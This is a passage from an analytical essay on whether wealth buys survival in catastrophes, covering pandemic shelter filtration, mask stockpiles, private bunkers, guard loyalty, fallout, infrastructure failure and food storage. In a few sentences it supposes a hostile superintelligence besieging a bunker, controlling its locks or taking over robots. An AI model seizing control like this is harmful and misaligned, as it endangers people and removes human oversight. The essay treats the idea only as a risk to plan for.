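An entrepreneur who wants to sell pandemic shelters has published a design based on an inflatable plastic tent. A fan blows air into the tent through a series of filters, and the tent stands inside a garage, barn or warehouse to protect it from the wind. He estimates that materials for six people would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 each, including power equipment and food for roughly a year. The estimate excludes labour and the company's other costs, so a finished shelter would cost more.

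The design tries to cope with extremely dirty air. It assumes that every cubic metre outside contains 10 million mirror bacteria, about as many bacteria of all kinds as researchers have measured in the worst dust storms. A shelter for four would take in somewhat less than 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, and the designer rounds up to a total of $10^{12}$ bacteria. He wants at most a 1% chance that even one gets through, since he assumes that one could kill everybody inside. With $d=0.01$ as the target, the protection factor has to be

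$$F=\frac{10^{12}}{0.01}=10^{14}.$$

The best evidence that filters can do this comes from Cold War plutonium plants, where a series of HEPA filters cleaned the air before it left the building. Tests at Los Alamos found an average protection factor of $10^{12}$ and a worst result of $10^{10}$. At the assumed concentration, a factor of $10^{12}$ would let in an average of one bacterium a year, which means a 63% chance that at least one gets in each year. A factor of $10^{10}$ would let in about 100 a year. The designer expects additional filters to provide the remaining protection, which is plausible, but the tests did not measure it.

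The design's assumption about the outside air may also be far too pessimistic. Snyder-Beattie expects mirror bacteria to be present almost everywhere but only in tiny amounts. If the concentration were 10,000 times lower than the design assumes, even a shelter that only matched the average Los Alamos result would reduce the yearly risk to 0.01%. He thinks there is a decent chance that an ordinary factor-100 mask would be enough outdoors. The same shelter could therefore be inadequate or much better than necessary, and nobody can tell which in advance.

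Going outside is riskier than staying in. The best protective suits the designer found have a protection factor of a little over 50,000. In air as contaminated as he assumes, a person wearing one would still inhale more than 100 bacteria in an hour, and could carry more back on the suit. An airlock and disinfectant would reduce the number carried back but not the number inhaled outside, so the occupants would have to limit their trips to times when the air was cleaner.

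Water is also a problem, since a stream full of dead animals could contain far more bacteria than air ever would. The designer recommends a well so deep that surface water takes a century or more to reach it. Such a well is easier to get for someone who can choose a house with this in mind than for someone who rents a flat.

If crops died, a family could be safe from infection and still starve once its stores ran out. Snyder-Beattie suggests feeding people on bacteria grown with natural gas, but that needs gas fields, power stations and factories, which no private shelter can provide.

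### Infection before the alarm

This equipment is useless to someone who is infected before putting it on. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, and severe illness usually appears eight to ten years after infection. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023) calls this kind of outbreak a "stealth" pandemic, as opposed to a fast-moving "wildfire" one. An airborne disease with a similarly long delay could infect most people, rich and poor, before anyone knew to protect themselves.

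Several groups are trying to find such diseases by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. Snyder-Beattie expected that the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which he funds, could detect a new virus before it had infected about 1% of a population, which he called "not very good". If infections doubled every three days, they would go from 1% to 64% of the population in 18 days, ignoring the slowdown as fewer people remained to infect. Detecting the virus at 0.1% would give about ten more days of warning but require roughly ten times as much sampling.

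*Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) compared several detection methods in a model. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, followed by wearable sensors, but both lost their advantage when the pathogen was highly transmissible.

An alarm raised when 1% of people were infected would still be useful to the other 99%. Someone who already had a mask could put it on that day, but a mask ordered online might not arrive until most of the warning time had gone. This advantage comes mainly from preparing in advance, which people with very little money can do.

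Rich people may be at greater risk before an outbreak is detected if they fly often and meet many people. Afterwards, they could pay for private tests and quarantine new arrivals. But a test helps only if scientists know what to look for, and a few weeks of quarantine won't reveal a disease that shows no symptoms for years, so a family could shut itself in a well-equipped shelter with a pilot, cook or child who is already infected.

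### What money adds

In the ten-dose example, if everyone who catches the disease dies, an ordinary person without a mask has almost no chance of surviving. A rich person with a protection factor of 100,000 is almost certain to survive, so the survival advantage is nearly 100 percentage points. A good $50 mask raises the ordinary person's chance of survival to 90.5%, which reduces the advantage to 9.5 points. If other people's masks also filter the air they breathe out, the ordinary person's risk of death falls to 0.1% and the advantage almost disappears.

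Public stockpiles would therefore reduce the survival advantage of wealth without making anyone less safe. Most governments seem to have far too few masks. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the 540 million N95s in the US national stockpile in 2022 would last the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days at one mask each per day. BlueDot Impact's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposes a two- to three-year campaign to persuade just one government to hold enough good respirators to last critical workers through a six-month pandemic.

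Some people without wealth have better protection than masks alone. Switzerland's communal bunkers and Finland's bomb shelters are also designed to withstand biological and chemical attacks. A Swiss bus driver may therefore be better protected than a foreign millionaire who has several masks but no safe place to remove them.

Money matters more once a shortage begins. Helena, an organisation that offered emergency finance for medical supplies in 2020, saw the price of an N95 mask rise from $1.20 to $12. Many people could still have paid that for one mask. Getting one was harder, because supplies were often available for only a few hours, foreign governments and profiteers bought them up, and some sellers promised the same stock to several buyers. A rich person could send an agent to a factory with cash, but would still be competing with governments. Buying a mask beforehand avoids that competition.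 According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*, early demand in another pandemic would probably far exceed both the US stockpile and what manufacturers could add.

Wealth helps most if people have to stay behind filters for years. Materials for the inflatable shelter cost around $46,400 for six people, which someone with several hundred thousand dollars in savings could afford. A much richer person could also buy spare fans, a deep well, more food and a second shelter in case the first one tore. They could buy a luxury bunker too, but the extra comfort would not lower $d$.

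A billionaire might get more protection by buying respirators for other people, because a private shelter that uses the public grid is safe only while utility workers are alive and willing to come to work. Snyder-Beattie estimates that 30 million respirators, enough for most of the Americans who would have to leave home to keep essential services running, would cost about $300 million at $10 each. Equipping the workers at one region's power stations and waterworks would cost far less, even at today's prices.

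## Private bunkers and the people needed to run them

Bunker companies promise buyers thick walls and private supplies of power, water and food, so that they can seal themselves in without any need for the public grid. How much this would improve a buyer's odds of survival depends partly on the engineering and partly on the people who would have to keep the bunker running.

### Purchases and rumours

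The best-documented private shelter belongs to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. His land on the Hawaiian island of Kauai now covers more than 2,300 acres, according to Fortune (2026). TIME reported that planning documents obtained by Wired show an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet, with its own energy and food supplies and a concrete-filled metal door. Wired reporter Guthrie Scrimgeour told The New Daily (2025) that the shelter has an access tunnel and an escape hatch.

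Its size is uncertain. County documents list a 4,500-square-foot "storm shelter", according to Hoodline (2024). Ron Hubbard, who runs the Texas company Atlas Survival Shelters and says he designed it, told Baxter, in *Apocalypse now?*, that it is about 2,000 square feet and cost perhaps $2 million. Der Spiegel's cover story of 27 November 2026 put it at roughly 460 square metres, according to UA.News' *Tech Billionaires Are Shaping a New World Order*. That is about 5,000 square feet, so it is probably Wired's figure converted to metric.

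Nobody outside the project knows what the shelter is for. Fortune (2024) reported that Zuckerberg said it was "like a basement", and his spokesperson told TIME that the county encourages homeowners to build shelters. Hubbard says the plans also label it a "storm shelter", but Baxter notes that planning permission is hard to get for anything called a bunker, so the label is weak evidence of the shelter's purpose.

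Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, estimated in *The New Yorker* in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires probably had some kind of "apocalypse insurance". Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026) explains that his estimate included people who had only bought a discreet house abroad, though it is sometimes repeated as a count of bunkers. The investor Peter Thiel applied to build a partly buried lodge in New Zealand, but the local council turned him down in 2022 because of the damage to the landscape. Bill Gates's bunkers are still a rumour, and Robb Report's *How Billionaires Are Future-Proofing Their Homes With Ultra-Luxe Private Bunkers* says only that he "is said to have" them.

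The commercial offers are easier to pin down, at least as advertisements:

| Offer | Advertised price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fortitude Ranch (US) | $2,000–20,000, plus $1,000 a person | A place in a shared, armed compound |
| Rising S, smallest model | $40,000 | A buried steel room of 8 by 12 feet |
| Vivos xPoint, South Dakota | About $55,000 | One of 575 bunkers, each for 10–24 people |
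| Atlas, a typical large order | $500,000 | Eight or nine rooms under the buyer's own land |
| Survival Condo, Kansas | $1.5–3 million | Half a floor or a full one in a missile silo for 75 people |
| SAFE's Aerie (US) | Up to $20 million | A suite in an underground club for 625 members |
| Oppidum | €7.5 million to $40 million | A custom-built bunker for one household |

The South Dakota price comes from RTÉ, which does not name the seller. The top price for Aerie comes from Newsweek's *Luxury 'doomsday bunker' for ultrarich unveiled by US firm*, which said the company planned to open Aerie in 2026. Someone with ordinary savings could afford the cheaper options in the table.

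Bunker sales are weak evidence of what buyers think AI could do. Naomi Corbi of SAFE, who has a commercial interest in selling bunkers, says that clients now bring up AI much more often, but that a single client will often mention three or four fears in one conversation, including Iran, cyberattacks and another pandemic. Vesti.bg's *ИИ, войни и масови безредици* relays her remarks from an October 2026 Newsweek report.

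### The bunker for OpenAI's scientists

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," and added that going into it would be optional. Karen Hao reports this in her book *Empire of AI*. According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), he said governments everywhere would want the technology so badly that the scientists who had made it would need protection. A researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring about "a rapture".

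If the stated reason was the real one, the plan makes some sense, because a guarded underground site could protect people from kidnappers, foreign agents or a riot. It would do much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could wait outside indefinitely and might control the locks. Personal wealth would not have affected who got in, because people would have received a place in the bunker through their job.

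### From the blast to the larder

A nuclear war tests a bunker in the most ways, starting with the blast, which arrives within seconds or minutes. A pressure of about 5 pounds per square inch above normal will wreck most houses. The silo that holds the Survival Condo can withstand 200, according to Paper, but only someone very close to an explosion needs that much strength, and being somewhere else costs less. *Sales of nuclear bunkers are soaring right now* (Mendoza, 2024) reports that experts consider private bunkers basically useless in a nuclear blast. It also cites advice from FEMA, the US disaster agency, that existing buildings can protect people from fallout.

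Fallout is radioactive dust, and it is dangerous mainly because of the gamma rays it gives off while lying on roofs and soil. Its radiation fades quickly at first. If $R_1$ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion, the rate after $t$ hours is roughly

$$R(t)=R_1\,t^{-1.2}.$$

The dose rate from fallout drops to a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks. About 9 centimetres of packed earth stops half of the gamma rays, so 90 centimetres cuts the dose by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. The Survival Condo's nine feet of concrete would cut it by a factor of trillions, but even with much thinner walls, most of the remaining dose comes in through the entrance and the air ducts. A cheap steel box under a metre of soil therefore protects against fallout nearly as well as a missile silo.

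The people inside also need fresh air. A resting person gives off about 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. If ten people sealed themselves into a 5,000-square-foot shelter with ceilings of ordinary height, carbon dioxide would reach 3% of the air in about a week, enough to cause headaches and laboured breathing. A shelter for longer stays has to draw in filtered air from outside, so it needs a fan and a surface intake, which somebody could block.

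A full bunker can also overheat. Each person gives off about 100 watts of heat, so the 24 people in a full Vivos bunker produce as much as a 2.4-kilowatt heater running constantly. Ventilation has to remove that heat and the moisture from their breath.

Water is too heavy to store for long stays. At four litres a day each, the Survival Condo's 75 residents would use about 110,000 litres a year, not counting washing. They would therefore need a well with a pump. A diesel generator supplying an average of 5 kilowatts for the pump, fans and lights would burn roughly 15,000 litres of fuel a year, and stored diesel deteriorates. Solar panels need no fuel, but they have to be on the surface, where dust can cover them and passers-by can see that the bunker has electricity.

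### A month, a year or for ever

Sellers make very different claims about how long their bunkers can support people. Atlas's larger bunkers can supply filtered air for 30 days, according to Baxter. InsideHook's *A Guide to Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (2017) reported that an early Vivos plan offered a year of food for 200 people. HuffPost Greece's *«Υπόγειες επαύλεις» για την ημέρα της κρίσης* says that Oppidum and Europa One, a bunker complex in Germany, offer several years of self-sufficiency. Larry Hall, who developed the Survival Condo, says it could support residents indefinitely with hydroponic vegetables, farmed fish, wind turbines and geothermal energy. None of these claims is based on people living through a real catastrophe.

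The time people would have to stay inside varies even more. The judgements here are rough:

| Reason for staying inside | Possible duration | Would 30 days be enough? | Would a year? | Would several years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout | Weeks, longer in the worst places | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic spread by people | Until there is a vaccine or treatment | No | Perhaps | Probably |
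| Collapse of power and trade | Months to many years | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Mirror bacteria in the soil and air | Possibly for ever | No | No | No |
| A hostile group or AI in control | No obvious end | No | No | No |

A bunker is most useful when the danger outside fades by itself. If the danger doesn't fade, extra supplies only delay when the occupants have to come out.

Endurance also depends on how many people are eating. If a bunker holds $S$ person-years of supplies and $n$ people live there, the supplies last

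$$T=\frac{S}{n}\text{ years.}$$

A family of five that stocks a bunker for five years has 25 person-years of supplies. If they bring ten guards and technicians, the supplies last 20 months. If each of those ten also brings a partner and a child, there are 35 people to feed and the supplies last less than nine months.

### Repairs, illness and coming out

Machines in a bunker break as often as machines anywhere else. As an invented example, suppose the occupants depend on 20 components, such as pumps, fans and inverters, each with a 5% chance of failing in any year. The chance that none fails is 36% over one year and about 0.6% over five. Long-term occupants therefore need a spare for nearly everything and someone who can fit it. *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (Rushkoff, 2022) makes the same point about private islands, where solar panels and water filters need regular servicing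 and the parts come by sea or air.

Growing food in a sealed space adds its own risks. If mould gets into a bunker's soil, the residents can't throw it out and order more, as the owner of an indoor farm on a city rooftop could. Hall calls the Survival Condo "a completely closed system" and sees that as an advantage over farms, which suffer from insects and bad weather. The nearest precedent is Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people, who knew they could leave, spent two years in the early 1990s trying to live on what they grew. Their managers had to pump in oxygen, and one of the crew later recalled infighting and malnutrition, according to The Conversation.

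Medical care has a similar weakness. Fox News reports that Aerie's medical suites will use AI to connect members to specialists around the clock and will provide intensive care if needed. After a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, there may be no specialists left to reach, and if AI caused the catastrophe, patients might not want to rely on the AI either. A doctor living on site with a stock of antibiotics would be more useful. Some precautions cost far less. Evan Osnos recounted in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday* that Steve Huffman, a co-founder of Reddit, had eye surgery so that he wouldn't depend on glasses or contact lenses.

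When their supplies run out, the occupants need farmland, seed, tools and people who know how to use them. J.C. Cole, a former head of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, planned his shelters around this problem. He showed Rushkoff a farm in New Jersey with goats and chickens, designed to shelter a group for a year or more. Cole said he kept roosters, so unlike most egg farmers he did not have to buy chicks.

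### What the higher prices pay for

Most of what distinguishes a $20 million bunker from a $500,000 one adds comfort rather than protection, and could be removed without anyone dying sooner. According to Hubbard, the cheaper one already has a generator room, a battery room and a decontamination room, along with two bedrooms, a kitchen and a bathroom. Oppidum's top model adds an armoured vault for art, and Aerie has ice baths and massage rooms. At the Survival Condo, one prospective buyer wanted the video screens that replace windows to show the view of Central Park from her New York home.

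Comfort offers some protection during a long stay, because people who can't bear the bunker may open it too early. Bright light, exercise and some privacy might have helped the crew of Biosphere 2. This is a better argument for a gym and private rooms than for luxuries such as a wine cellar.

Spare machinery, a deep well, a second exit, extra supplies and another bunker elsewhere would give the rich more protection. Hubbard says even very rich clients rarely spend a million dollars on one bunker and would rather have a modest one at each home, since a shelter in Los Angeles is no use to an owner who is in New York when the trouble starts. That seems sensible, although each additional site needs someone to look after it.

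### Who would obey the owner?

Rushkoff, a media theorist, describes advising five very rich men in the desert, at least two of them billionaires. They asked him about Alaska and New Zealand, then about air supplies and groundwater. Then the head of a brokerage house, who had nearly finished building an underground bunker system, asked, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" The group spent the rest of the hour on that question. One of the men had a dozen Navy SEALs ready to come to his compound at his signal, but he did not know how to pay them once even his cryptocurrency was worthless.

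Rushkoff names none of the men, so readers have only his word for the conversation. The problem of keeping guards loyal is real whether or not it happened as he tells it. Guards work for wages because wages buy food, housing and schooling outside the bunker. Once nobody is selling those things, the wages are worthless, and armed guards could take the bunker's supplies for themselves.

One of the men's ideas was to put locks on the food that only the owner could open. That gives the guards a reason to keep him alive, but also a reason to hurt him until he tells them the combination. Another was to make guards wear disciplinary collars, but it is hard to see why a capable soldier would agree to this, and the owner would be vulnerable while he slept. The men also considered robots. Robots that worked without human help would solve the problem of loyalty, but an owner hiding from an AI catastrophe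 would be trusting his life to machines that the same AI might be able to take over.

An owner who lost his authority could still survive in the bunker if the guards chose their own leader and went on feeding him. The danger to his life is greatest when supplies are short and he has no skill that the others need, such as repairing pumps.

Rushkoff told the men to treat their guards like friends now, and they rolled their eyes. A practical version of his advice is to house the guards' families too. A guard whose children are outside may leave to find them, or may open the door to let them in. Housing them also reduces what the staff would gain by turning on the owner. If the bunker held 25 person-years of supplies and only ten staff and the owner's family of five, driving out the owner's family would make the food last 30 months instead of 20. With the staff's families inside as well, it would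 add only about six weeks. But everyone would start with less than nine months of food, and hungry people may fight over six weeks. To give all 35 people five years, the owner would have to store 175 person-years of supplies instead of 25. A billionaire could easily pay for that, but someone who had spent most of their savings on the bunker could not.

Zuckerberg's compound may have some of the necessary space. Two planned buildings have 16 bedrooms in total, and his spokesperson told The New Daily that the new buildings were short-term housing for family, friends and staff. The plans don't show that he means to shelter the staff in a disaster.

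Sharing ownership goes further. The residents of the Survival Condo own their apartments, so none of them needs to command the others, but if they are all investors, they still need a plumber and a doctor. It might be better to give the plumber and the doctor permanent places, in writing and well before any disaster, so that they would be defending their own home. No court could enforce the contract afterwards, but people who have practised an arrangement for years may keep to it out of habit and because they still need one another.

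Cole's answer was to surround the shelter with a community. For $3 million, an investor would get a place in a guarded compound and a stake in a network of local farms. The farms would make the neighbours less likely to go hungry. He told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman at the end of the driveway with a baby, asking for food. Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about him in 2022.

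A community does make secrecy harder. Cole himself kept the location of his second farm secret, and many bunker owners make their builders sign non-disclosure agreements. But the builders still know where the bunker is, and the island Zuckerberg chose is public knowledge. For someone that famous, good relations with neighbours would probably offer more protection than secrecy.

### Places for everyone in Switzerland

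A private bunker gives less of an advantage in Switzerland, where nearly everyone has a shelter. The country has been building shelters since the 1960s, many of them in the cellars of apartment blocks, where residents keep wine and skis in peacetime. Each person gets about one square metre, behind a heavy concrete door, with a ventilator that people can crank by hand if the power fails. Finland has some 55,000 shelters with room for 85% of its people, according to HeadTopics' *Luxusbunker für die Apokalypse*, and uses some of them as swimming pools and playgrounds.

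Suppose, again using invented figures, that heavy fallout killed 40% of people without a proper shelter and 5% of people with one. In a city without public shelters, a private bunker would give its owner an advantage of 35 percentage points over an ordinary resident. In a Swiss town, where ordinary residents also have shelters, both would have a 95% chance of surviving, so the bunker would give no advantage. The Swiss owner would also have less reason to fear neighbours trying to get in.

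Wealth would start to matter again after the first few weeks, because Swiss shelters protect people from weapons but are not stocked with years of food. In Lungern, Switzerland, Brünig Mega Safe is digging vaults 100 metres inside a mountain, with armed guards around the clock and 99-year leases, according to HuffPost Greece. Its clients use them to store gold, art and collectors' cars, and some are fitting out private rooms where they could stay for a while.

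## Food, water and power when supply systems fail

A catastrophe can kill people whose homes are undamaged. Cities need electricity, fuel and food deliveries every day, and if AI-driven attacks or a war stopped these supplies for long enough, most residents would die of thirst, disease or hunger.

### How quickly people would die

Electricity matters most at first, because both water and fuel need pumps. A town's water towers often hold only about a day's supply. Filling stations can't pump diesel without power, so lorries soon stop, and supermarkets usually have a few days' worth of most foods. Hospital generators run until their fuel is gone. These rough times start when the last supply runs out:

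| What runs out | Who dies first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Power for ventilators | Intensive-care patients | Minutes to hours |
| All drinking water | Anyone | About three days, less in great heat |
| Insulin | People with type 1 diabetes | Days to a few weeks |
| Dialysis | People with kidney failure | One to two weeks |
| Clean water and working sewers | Small children and the old | Weeks |
| All food | Children and thin adults | Weeks, and about two months for a healthy adult |

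Dirty water would probably kill more people than thirst, since most towns have a river or a pond and thirsty people will drink from it. Money would help some people with chronic illnesses. A rich diabetic could buy a solar-powered fridge and a large stock of insulin, which usually keeps for a year or more if it stays cold. Home dialysis would be harder to sustain, because one session can use more than 100 litres of purified water.

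Long blackouts have killed few people, partly because hunger kills slowly enough for help to arrive. Hurricane Maria knocked out almost all of Puerto Rico's power in 2017, and less than 20% was back after a month, according to *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024). Researchers at George Washington University estimated that the storm and its aftermath caused 2,975 extra deaths in just under six months, or about one for every 1,100 residents. Ships and aircraft brought food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and many more people would have died if the mainland had lost power too.

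A supply failure would have to hit many countries at once and outlast their stores to kill most of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a local failure spreads through the links between power, transport, finance and health care only if spare equipment, other suppliers and emergency services also fail. A war could cause such a failure more easily than a single cyberattack, because it destroys large transformers, which can take years to replace, and kills the people who would install them. Even then, roughly two billion people depend on small farms, and losing the power grid would hardly affect some of them. A farmer in Malawi with a full grain store could have better odds of surviving than a London banker, at least until fertiliser ran short.

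### The warnings of late 2026

On 3 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The warning covers food, energy, transport and health care. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* links it to an October attack on refrigeration in French supermarkets that forced them to throw food away.

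In August, American agencies warned of an "active threat" to equipment that controls pumps for energy, water and farming companies (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous AI-assisted attacks, some on infrastructure operators. On 5 December the FBI said such campaigns had been going on since at least October (Hindustan Times, *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

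All of this is still far from mass starvation. The tools let attackers work faster and against more targets but don't change their basic methods, CISA said in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Rob Karas, a CISA official, compared a week of outages in November with the previous 52 weeks and found them only "up a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). The warnings are good evidence that short disruptions will become more common, but weak evidence that anyone could keep the world's grids down for a year.

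The length of an outage may depend on whether engineers can run a power station or waterworks in isolation. The National CIO Review's *Cyber Security Byte* (2026) reports that CISA now advises operators to plan for a conflict in which the internet, telephones and outside suppliers become unreliable. Such planning at a town's waterworks would protect rich and poor residents alike.

### The price of a year's food

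An adult needs about 2,300 kcal a day, or 840,000 kcal a year. Dry grain contains roughly 3,500 kcal per kilogram, so a year's calories weigh

$$\frac{2{,}300\times 365}{3{,}500}\approx 240\text{ kg}.$$

American wheat for export cost $282 a tonne in April 2026, according to the World Bank (2026), so 240 kg would have cost about $68. The same weight of Thai rice would have cost $97. Prices have changed since then, but not enough to matter here. Cereals cost 7.6% more in November than a year earlier, according to *World food prices extend monthly fall in November* (2026). An increase of that size would add about $5 to the cost of the wheat.

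Few households can buy grain at a port. Basket Report's *Rice, white, long grain, uncooked* lists an average US shop price of $1.07 a pound, which makes 240 kg of rice $566. Target's *Augason Farms Hard White Wheat Emergency Food* lists wheat in sealed pails at $39.99 for 24 pounds. At that price, wheat for the year costs about $880, thirteen times the export price, and the buyer also needs a mill to grind it.

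Someone who ate only grain would get ill. Without vitamin C, life-threatening scurvy can develop within a few months, according to Brigham Young University's *An Approach to Longer-Term Food Storage* (2024). Its one-year food list for an adult includes wheat, rice, oats, pasta, beans, powdered milk, sugar, oil and dried fruit and vegetables. These weigh about 235 kg in total, almost the same as a year's supply of grain alone. The Lindon Home Storage Center, which serves members of a church that encourages food storage, priced a similar year's supply at about $910 in 2022.

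Harrison and Andress, in *Preparing an Emergency Food Supply, Long Term Food Storage*, suggest a heavier and plainer store with large amounts of wheat, maize and soybeans. This provides roughly 3,300 kcal a day, which would suit someone farming by hand better than someone sheltering indoors.

A year's supply of water at a gallon a day is about 1,400 litres, so most people would do better to buy a filter and collect rain. Cooking grain and beans on a gas stove might take 28 kg of propane a year, or about three barbecue cylinders. Boiling all the drinking water as well would take two or three more cylinders.

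The table gives rough costs for one person. The food row scales the Lindon price up and down, and the other rows are guesses:

| | Two weeks | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed food | $35 | $910 | $9,100 |
| Water containers and filters | $20 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Stove and fuel | $40 | $250 | $2,000 |
| Bins, mill, vitamins | $5 | $150 | $500 |
| Total | $100 | $1,610 | $12,600 |

Many people with ordinary incomes could save up for the one-year supply, though someone in a small flat might not have room for it. A ten-year supply for a family of four would cost about $50,000, which someone with several hundred thousand dollars could easily afford but someone with a few weeks' expenses in the bank could not.

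A ten-year store also needs more planning. For two weeks, almost any mixture of food will do, and vitamin shortages usually take more than three months to cause symptoms, according to UC ANR (2020), the University of California's farming and food advice service. In airtight containers with little oxygen, wheat and white rice keep for over 30 years and powdered milk for about 15. But Brigham Young University says cooking oil and peanut butter last about a year, so after that the family would need soybeans, nuts or animals for fat. The university considers vitamin C tablets good for many years, but Harrison and Andress would replace them every two years.

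### Hunger where there is food

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to get food, which can happen even where there is enough of it. A person can grow food, buy it, earn it by working or receive it from the state or relatives. Sen called everything a person can lawfully obtain in these ways their entitlement. A famine happens when many people's entitlements no longer include enough food to survive.

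His main example was Bengal in 1943, where he estimated that about three million people died. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5% below the previous five-year average and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. People short of money put off haircuts, and in some districts the price of a haircut fell by 70–80% relative to food, so barbers went hungry even though they still had their skills and tools. Meanwhile, many workers in Calcutta could buy subsidised rice.

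Some historians think Sen underestimated the shortage. Mark Tauger, for example, argued that plant disease ruined much more of the 1942 rice crop than official figures showed. Even if Tauger is right about the harvest, Sen could still be right about who starved, because a smaller crop doesn't explain why labourers died while most clerks in Calcutta survived.

The theory suggests that the rich would be less secure in a long power failure than they were in Bengal. A millionaire's entitlement to food is almost entirely the ability to buy it. If banks and card payments stopped working, the millionaire could lose that ability in an afternoon, even while grain elevators a few hundred kilometres away were still full. A farmer would still have the crop. Cash, gold or goods to trade might help the millionaire for a time, if someone nearby had food to sell and still wanted them.

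### When the whole world is short

In a global famine, food itself would be in short supply. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the famines that nuclear wars could cause when smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years. *Extinction of the human species* reports their estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion, most of humanity, after one between the US and Russia. In the second war, nearly all the deaths would come from hunger in places that were not bombed.

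According to the same review, a team led by Jon Reisner expects less soot and therefore less severe effects. Xia's team also assumed that trade between countries stopped. To count deaths, the team assumed that as many people as possible would get 1,911 kcal a day, the least the researchers thought would keep a person alive, and that everyone else would die. The tally therefore estimates how many people the food could support without predicting who they would be.

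Stored grain could feed people for the first months of a nuclear winter, which could last for years. Capital's *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi* reports that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization expects world cereal stocks of 979.9 million tonnes at the end of the 2026–27 season, against yearly use of 2,974 million tonnes. That is about four months' normal use, but much of the world's grain goes to animals and fuel. If people ate all the stored grain and shared it equally, each would get about 118 kg, or nearly six months' calories.

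"Resilient foods", which need little sunlight or can grow in the cold, might fill part of the gap. ALLFED and others study examples such as seaweed, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot, the amount in Xia's scenario of a war between the US and Russia. It treats the state of industry, energy and trade after the war as major uncertainties.

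As in a pandemic shelter, a rich family would struggle to grow gas-fed bacteria without outside industry. The electricity would be easier to supply. Feeding one person this way takes about 6% of current US electricity production per head, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025). That is somewhat under 100 watts of constant power, which a few solar panels could provide in normal sunshine. Because these foods depend on industry, they look more likely to save a whole population than a private compound. If governments produced enough of them, wealth would matter less.

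### Prices, rations and closed borders

Suppose harvests and stocks could give only 40% of the world's people 2,300 kcal a day. If trade continued and the food went to the highest bidders, the richest 40% would live. The rich would not necessarily have an advantage over their neighbours, though. An American on a median income is richer than roughly nine-tenths of the world's people, so a bus driver and a billionaire in the United States would both eat. The billionaire's extra money would matter only if far less food were left, or if the driver lost the job that paid for food.

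Governments would probably prevent that kind of auction. India banned wheat exports in 2022 after a heatwave damaged its harvest, a tiny shock by comparison. If every exporter did the same with its food, a millionaire in Singapore, which imports more than 90% of its food, could be worse off than a clerk in Argentina. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* assumes that trade stops completely for New Zealand, one of the islands that might feed themselves. Rich people would then probably benefit most from having bought the right to live in a country with food before the borders closed.

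Rationing further reduces the advantage of wealth. If everyone got an equal share of the 40% supply, each person would have 920 kcal a day, and almost everyone without another source of food would eventually die. A government that understood this might instead feed farmers, soldiers and engineers first. A rich person with no useful skill would then get food last, unless they had political influence or could buy it on the black market.

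If food were rationed equally, a small private store would be very valuable. A person receiving 920 kcal a day would need another 991 kcal a day, or about 103 kg of grain a year, to reach the 1,911 kcal that Xia's team used. That much rice costs about $240 in an American shop. A poor household with a few sacks of grain could survive a year that a rich household with none might not.

But governments can take stores too. In 1932 and 1933 Soviet officials seized grain at gunpoint from villages in Ukraine, a major farming region, and millions of people starved. They had grown the food themselves, which in Sen's terms is the most direct entitlement. In the US, the Defense Production Act already forbids hoarding materials that the president has declared scarce. Officials would find a warehouse in a company's name more easily than a few hundred kilos of rice in a cellar. Very large stores might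 therefore be less secure than medium-sized ones, however much the owner spent on guards.

### A week and a few hundred pounds

In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Norman (2026) suggests spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation. The post recommends a reusable respirator, better computer security and enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks. People with plenty of space and money might store enough for a month or two, though Norman thinks the benefit of the extra is less clear.

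Like Beckstead on refuges, Norman sets aside disasters that are too mild or too deadly. Preparation is worthwhile only in what Norman calls "messy middle" scenarios, in which things go badly wrong but a prepared person can still get through. Norman wants readers to prepare cheaply for these and then go back to preventing disasters.

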